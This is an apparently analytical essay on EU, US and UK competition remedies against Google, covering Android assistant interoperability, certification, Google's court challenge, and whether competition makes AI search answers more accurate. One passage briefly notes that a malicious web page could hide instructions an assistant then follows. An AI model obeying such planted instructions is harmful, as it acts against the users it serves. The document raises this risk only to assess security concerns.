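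The decision covers 11 features, which are listed on a second page of the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) counts 12. The April draft had a separate item for integration with Google's own services, which Wolters Kluwer believes the Commission kept and renamed "features for access to resources". In the Commission's list, that phrase is a heading for three other features, and access to Gmail, Calendar and other Google apps now comes under "structured on-device integration".

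| Feature | What a rival assistant will be able to do | Certification allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Long press on the home button or bar | Open when the user holds it down | No |
| Always-on wake word | Respond to its own spoken phrase, even with the screen off | No |
| Ambient data | Use live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Access to stored app data | Search data that the apps and the user have agreed to share | Yes |
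| Context-aware intelligence | Offer suggestions based on what the user is doing | Yes |
| Structured on-device integration | Carry out tasks in other apps, such as sending a message | Yes |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps in a background window | Yes |
| System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| System-level on-device models | Use the AI models built into Android on equal terms | No |
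| On-device model implementation | Install and run its own models on the phone | No |
| Background execution | Keep working when the user isn't looking at the app | No |

Users must consent before an assistant can use any of these features. Google can't reserve them for the phone's default assistant, so someone could keep Gemini as the default and still let a rival assistant book a taxi.

Google has to include the features in Android 18 by 1 August 2027. It has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

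The US judgment limits the conditions Google can put in contracts with phone makers, which helps rival assistants get onto phones. The EU decision determines what those assistants can do once they are there. An assistant that opens from the side button but can't read the screen or send a message would still be a poor substitute for Gemini.

### Who decides which assistants are safe?

Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, said the decision would give outside apps powerful permissions without the vetting that phone makers now provide, as PPC Land reported. Apple (2026) made similar objections to the draft, warning among other things that phones might record people by accident while listening for a wake word. Apple has an interest in the outcome because the Commission has imposed comparable duties on the iPhone.

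The security concern is reasonable. An assistant that can operate other apps could send a message to the wrong person or order something the user didn't want. A malicious web page might also contain hidden instructions that the assistant follows.

The Commission lets Google require certification for the five most sensitive features. Google must publish draft conditions by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment can take no more than four weeks. Independent bodies will certify assistants alongside Google, and the conditions must be objective and the same for everyone.

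Wolters Kluwer criticises this arrangement for giving Google too much control over its competitors. Google approves the independent certifiers, can revoke a certificate and chooses the body that hears appeals. It can temporarily suspend an assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause immediate harm to users. Some of the conditions are vague, such as the requirement that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". The five restricted features are among the most valuable to a rival because they let an assistant understand what the user is doing and act on it.

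In its earlier decision on Apple, the Commission said that a gatekeeper can't have discretion over which companies benefit from this duty. AI assistants may justify a different approach because they can do more damage than the headphones and watches at issue in that case. That risk is a reason to check assistants, but it doesn't justify letting Google, their main competitor, run the checks. The four-week limit will help with delays, but it won't help a company that Google rejects under a vague condition.

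Outsiders will also see less of how Google carries out the decision than the Commission first proposed. The draft would have required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports. The final decision requires a public version of only the last report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others.

### Google's court challenge

Google challenged both decisions in the EU's General Court in September 2026, arguing that they weaken privacy and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Oliver Bethell, Google's senior director for competition, said that sharing people's most personal queries without adequate safeguards would cause "irreversible harm to user privacy". Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* also quotes Google as saying that Android is already open to rivals.

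Google also asked for a suspension, because a court challenge doesn't pause a Commission decision (The News International, *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*, 2026). No ruling on that request appears to have been published. Without a suspension, the deadlines still apply, so Google had to finish the anonymised dataset by November and must set the final price by January.

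To get a suspension, Google has to show that it has a serious case and that waiting for the judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm. The court then weighs that harm against the public interest in enforcing the decision. Google's privacy argument helps show that the harm would be irreparable, because nobody can recall personal data once it has leaked. But EU courts generally look for harm to the company seeking the suspension, and Google's public statements are mostly about harm to its users. Google would probably also need to show damage to its own business, such as the loss of trade secrets.

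The data decision is more urgent for Google than the Android one because sharing starts in January. If the court lets sharing begin and later annuls the decision, recipients could delete the records but would already have used them to improve their search engines. If the court suspends the decision and Google eventually loses, rivals will have gone without the data for perhaps several more years.

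### The British rules

In October 2025 the UK regulator, the CMA, gave Google strategic market status, which required a finding that the company had substantial and entrenched market power in general search. The designation lasts five years. The CMA has to consult on each rule before imposing it, whereas the DMA comes with a standard list of duties. The CMA's process is slower but lets the regulator fit each rule to the company.

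The CMA treats AI Overviews and AI Mode as part of general search, but treats the Gemini assistant as a separate product. A rule on ranking can therefore cover the websites that Google features in an AI Overview, but not those that the Gemini app recommends. However, the CMA's publisher rules do restrict how Google uses content from its search crawler in Gemini.

In January 2026 the CMA proposed rules on fair ranking and choice screens alongside those for publishers. Under the ranking proposal, Google would have to show that it ranks results fairly, including in its AI answers, and give businesses an effective way to complain. This is broader than the DMA's ban on self-preferencing, since a business could object to unfair treatment even if Google had no competing service. The choice screen proposal would require Google to show a choice of search engines on Android phones and in Chrome. These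 proposals bind Google only once the CMA imposes them, as it did with the publisher rules in June.

European experience suggests that choice screens alone won't change much. According to a University of Antwerp analysis cited by PPC Land, DMA remedies had moved about six million EU users to Firefox, but Google still had around 90% of the search market. Firefox uses Google as its default search engine, so many of those users probably still search with Google. A choice screen for search engines addresses this more directly, but people who know only Google are likely to choose it again. Such a screen would also do little for chatbots unless they could appear on it.

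## Would more competition make the answers more accurate?

More competition would probably improve AI answers on rare and recent subjects, where Google's rivals lack good search results. It is less likely to reduce errors that users don't notice, because a company wins few customers by fixing them. The US, EU and UK competition orders do little about those errors.

### Can a monopolist let quality slip?

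In a competitive market, a search engine that got worse would lose users and the advertising revenue they bring. In his 2024 ruling, Judge Mehta cited an internal 2020 study in which Google found that it would not lose search revenue if it made its results significantly worse. Mehta treated this as evidence of monopoly power, much like the ability to raise prices without losing customers.

The study looked at revenue rather than accuracy, and it doesn't show that Google let its search engine decline. Google told the court that it sets yearly goals for improving quality "as measured by IS score", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve*. The IS ("information satisfaction") score comes from people who rate search results for Google. Mehta also found that Google had kept innovating, so it evidently has reasons to maintain quality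 besides the fear of losing users.

Worse search results can harm users without reducing Google's revenue. Ryan Moulton, who has worked on Google's search rankings for more than 18 years, complained on X about how lawsuits have used his work. "When search results are worse, people attempt fewer tasks," he wrote, as Search Engine Roundtable reported. He may not have meant the 2020 study, but his point helps to interpret it. If people brought 100 tasks to Google and needed 1.5 searches for each, they would make 150 searches. If the results got worse, they might bring only 90 tasks but need 1.67 searches for each, and would still make about 150. Google could show as many adverts as before, even though people had given up on ten tasks.

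People know a search has failed when they get a page of useless links, but they may not notice when a fluent AI answer is false, and may think the question is settled.

### Rivals need good search results

Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of product for ChatGPT, testified for the government in April 2025. He said that in July 2024 OpenAI had asked Google for access to its search technology, after having problems with its existing search supplier. OpenAI was then building a search product called SearchGPT, according to The Information. OpenAI told Google in an email that access "would enable us to provide a better product to users", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI would buy Google's Chrome, exec testifies at trial* (2025). Google declined in August because the deal would involve too many competitors, Business Standard reported.

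Google had no general rule against supplying AI competitors. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google provided search results to Meta to ground Meta's language models.

Turley said that Google's results would help ChatGPT immediately with current information, while building a good index would take years. OpenAI's first goal was to answer 80% of ChatGPT's searches from its own index. The remaining 20% are much harder because they depend on web pages that OpenAI rarely sees or doesn't know about. Gabriel Weinberg, the chief executive of DuckDuckGo, testified that people leave his search engine for Google because of rare searches.

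A calculation with invented figures shows how much access to Google could help. If a chatbot's own index supplied a good page for 95% of common searches and 70% of rare ones, the overall rate would be:

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%

If Google's results raised the share of rare searches with a good page to 90%, the overall share would be 94%. The share without a good page would fall from 10% to 6%, a substantial improvement, but the chatbot could still misreport the good pages.

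Turley also said that OpenAI has less power than Google to persuade publishers to let it crawl their pages, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Exec Says Google Data Access Could Aid Rival AI*. Google's head of Search, Elizabeth Reid, testified that publishers don't often block other companies' crawlers. Mehta found little evidence of how common the problem was.

The evidence that Google's search data makes AI answers more accurate is thin. Google has the most search data, yet Mehta found that its models had no distinct lead over competitors in factual accuracy. The government's expert on language models, Greg Durrett, said that a better index should logically produce better grounded answers, but he gave no opinion on whether Google's AI products were superior. Mehta therefore refused to make Google share the data it uses to train AI models for search. His finding about accuracy relied on technical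 benchmarks, which may contain few of the rare and recent questions where search results matter most.

The data that Google must share in the United States may also help less than Mehta hoped. In Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*, the Knight-Georgetown Institute points out that the index data leaves out Google's measures of a page's popularity and quality. The data does include when Google last visited each page, but a single snapshot can't show how often Google returns. A rival might find a page about a medicine but not know how often to check it for changes, so its chatbot could give an outdated dose.

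The shared records of user searches have a similar weakness. Tech Policy Press notes that 15% of each day's Google queries are new, and that Google alone had seen 93% of the queries in a sample examined by the government's expert. Occasional batches of old queries would help only a little in answering new ones, though the daily batches required in the EU should be more useful.

### More companies, but the same sources?

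Having several providers makes it less likely that everyone gets the same wrong answer, but only if the providers make different mistakes. Syndication could make their mistakes more similar. If several chatbots base their answers on Google's results, one bad page in those results could cause the same error in all of them.

Suppose two chatbots are each wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions. But if they share search results that make both wrong on 5% of questions, and their other errors are independent, both are wrong on about 5.3%. A second opinion would then catch about half of the first chatbot's errors, rather than 90%.

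Brave, which makes a browser and a search engine, is the only American company besides Google and Microsoft with an index that can supply all of its own search results. It also sells search results, so cheap supplies from Google would hurt its business. In the US case, Brave warned that very cheap access to Google's results would encourage companies to put their own brand on those results instead of building an index. Mehta accepted this argument and rejected the government's proposal to make Google syndicate its results for no more than the extra cost of supplying them. The limits on how much each rival can take, which tighten over time, should also push companies to develop independent sources.

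### Did competition hurry Google's launches?

Competition can push a company to release a product before it is ready. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and The New York Times reported within weeks that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft presented its new version of Bing. Google's promotional material for Bard contained the error about the James Webb telescope.

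In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that a Google worker who tested Bard had called it "a pathological liar", and that a manager had overruled a risk assessment that Bard wasn't ready. The report was based partly on interviews with current and former employees. These accounts and the dates make it likely that competition led Google to launch Bard sooner. They don't show how many errors a delay would have prevented, since chatbots still hallucinate after years of further work.

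Haste is a weaker explanation for AI Overviews' advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. Google had offered an early version of the feature as an optional experiment since May 2023, a year before turning it on for everyone in the United States. Competition from ChatGPT and Bing may have influenced the decision to release it widely, but no public evidence appears to show that Google skipped a test or lowered a standard to keep up. A longer trial with volunteers might also have missed these errors, because hardly anyone asked about eating rocks until the screenshots spread.

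Less competition would also have had a drawback, because a dominant company has more to lose from an embarrassing mistake than a newcomer and may wait longer to release a product. Waiting protects people from errors but also delays a product they may find useful. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, but the company didn't release a chatbot to rival ChatGPT until 2023.

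The competition orders may not add much to the pressure on Google, which was already competing with several well-funded companies before any order took effect. Sissie Hsiao, who had led the Gemini app, testified in 2025 that she had never seen fiercer competition in more than 20 years in technology.

### Competing on what users notice

A rival can win users by being more accurate only if they can tell that it is. In a hypothetical market with two search engines, users notice one error in ten and lose a minute to each one they notice. The fast engine gets ten answers in 100 wrong. The careful engine checks its answers and gets only five wrong, but takes a second longer per answer. Over 100 answers, users lose an average of 60 seconds to noticed errors on the fast engine, and 130 seconds to noticed errors and extra waiting on the careful one, so they have reason to prefer the less accurate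 engine.

| Per 100 questions | Fast engine | Careful engine |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 10 | 5 |
| Errors the user notices | 1 | 0.5 |
| Time lost to noticed errors | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Extra waiting | 0 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Total cost the user notices | 60 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Total cost if the user noticed every error | 600 seconds | 400 seconds |

In this example, users prefer the careful engine only if they notice more than a third of the errors. If they notice one in ten, they prefer the fast engine, and someone who asked 20 questions a month would need about ten months to notice one fewer mistake with the careful one. More competition would make both companies try harder to please users, which here means cutting the extra second.

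People seem to check answers very little. There is evidence that few readers open cited pages, and the US District Court for the District of Columbia describes a little-used button that Google added to the Gemini app to help with hallucinations. The button let users corroborate an answer through Google Search, but Hsiao said they "very rarely" clicked it. She also called it "a failure of the product" if someone had to search after using Gemini. Making further searches unnecessary is a reasonable goal for a convenient assistant, but it gives Google little reason to encourage checking.

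The share of errors that people notice also depends on the subject. Anyone who arrives at a closed shop knows that the opening hours were wrong, but a patient may never connect a side effect with bad advice about combining two medicines. Competition should therefore improve accuracy more for shop hours than for medicine, where errors can do more harm.

A business that pays for a language model can test the model's accuracy on its own documents, and developers publish benchmark scores to attract such customers. Mehta found that AI companies constantly overtake one another on quality. Improvements made for business customers can reach the public when a company uses the same model in its search engine. But for its free answers, a search company can choose a cheaper model or quicker retrieval, as Google does with FastSearch.

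A search engine with a small market share doesn't necessarily give better answers. In NPR's test with propaganda stories, Bing's AI summaries did much worse than Google's, even though Microsoft has far more users to gain. The test had only 30 questions, so it is weak evidence about the two products in general.

### When safety becomes a reason to refuse

Opening Google to rivals creates risks, and Google can cite them to keep rivals out. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, privacy experts for both sides agreed that sharing raw search records would expose people and that technical measures could protect them. Those measures make the data less useful, especially for rare queries. The filters Google first used in the EU removed nearly all unique queries, which were largely the ones rivals needed most.

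A dominant company can therefore be right about a risk and still choose a safeguard that leaves its competitors with almost nothing. In the US case, Google argued that Mehta should refuse to make it share user data because the government hadn't specified the privacy measures. Mehta called the privacy concern valid but held that the government could settle the details later with help from the Technical Committee. In the EU, the Commission decides how Google must anonymise the records. Google doesn't make the final decision in either case, but regulators still depend on its knowledge of the data.

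Google keeps more control over AI assistants on Android phones because it helps certify its rivals, though the conditions must be the same for everyone. Putting Gemini through the same assessment and publishing the result would help show whether Google is using safety as a pretext.

Wrong answers are also harder to catch when an assistant acts on them. Someone who reads that a pharmacy sells a medicine can check before ordering it. If an assistant places the order itself, the user may not see the mistake until the wrong medicine arrives. The share of wrong answers that people rely on could then approach 100%, so the certification conditions would have to cover ordinary mistakes as well as hacking.

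### Measures aimed at accuracy

Governments could also act on accuracy directly, for example by requiring search engines to undergo independent audits, publish their error rates, withhold AI answers on risky subjects, or let users turn AI answers off. None of these measures is among the main requirements of the US judgment, the EU's July 2026 decisions or the British publisher rules.

| Measure | What it could achieve | Main weakness | Nearest requirement in a competition order |
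|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Find errors that the company missed or didn't disclose | Results depend on the questions chosen | US and EU audits of how rivals protect shared data |
| Published error rates | Let people compare search engines | Companies may test themselves on easy questions | UK figures for publishers on how people use AI answers |
| Withholding answers | Prevent errors where they are most dangerous | Also removes correct answers | UK right for publishers to keep pages out of AI answers |
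| Off switch | Let people avoid AI answers they don't want | Few people change default settings | US right for phone makers to disable Google AI products they haven't licensed |

The British publisher rules come closest to regulating accuracy, because they require Google to take reasonable steps to attribute content accurately. That would help if an AI answer credited a newspaper with a claim the newspaper never made, but not if Google accurately attributed a false claim to the website that published it.

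The effects of the four measures could differ greatly. In the earlier example of 100 searches, five of them about health, AI answers caused 4.8 units of harm, all of it from the health searches. An off switch used by 5% of people would reduce the harm to about 4.6 units if those people searched like everyone else. Halving the error rate would reduce the harm to 2.4 units. Withholding every AI answer about health would remove all 4.8 units but also about a third of all AI answers, including many correct ones. Some people would find bad advice through the links instead.

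Google already withholds some answers, as it did with Covid searches and the liver test summaries. A narrower rule might block specific doses or test ranges but still allow general explanations of an illness. Regulators would need audits to decide what the rule should cover, because Google doesn't publish enough detail about its own quality checks.

Audits would work best with secret questions that change regularly, so that companies couldn't prepare for them. Auditors would have to repeat each question, since the answers vary. They should count how often a search engine gives no AI answer and report results by subject. Otherwise, a company could improve its score by answering only easy questions, or hide a high error rate in medicine behind a low average.

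Published error rates could also help competition improve accuracy. In the example of the two engines, users would learn that the careful engine makes half as many mistakes, a difference they rarely notice themselves. The company that runs it could then advertise its accuracy, and its rival would have a reason to improve.

US antitrust courts are poorly placed to order such measures. A remedy has to address harm to competition, which is partly why Mehta rejected the publisher opt-out. He also acknowledged that he had no expertise in engineering AI and wrote that courts should approach remedies with "a healthy dose of humility".

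The CMA has a clearer route, because the British law lets it impose rules that promote trust and transparency. It could argue that people need error rates to make an informed choice between search engines. In the EU, the Digital Services Act already requires very large search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The audits check whether a company meets its duties under the act, including the duty to reduce systemic risks, but they don't have to produce an error rate for its AI answers.
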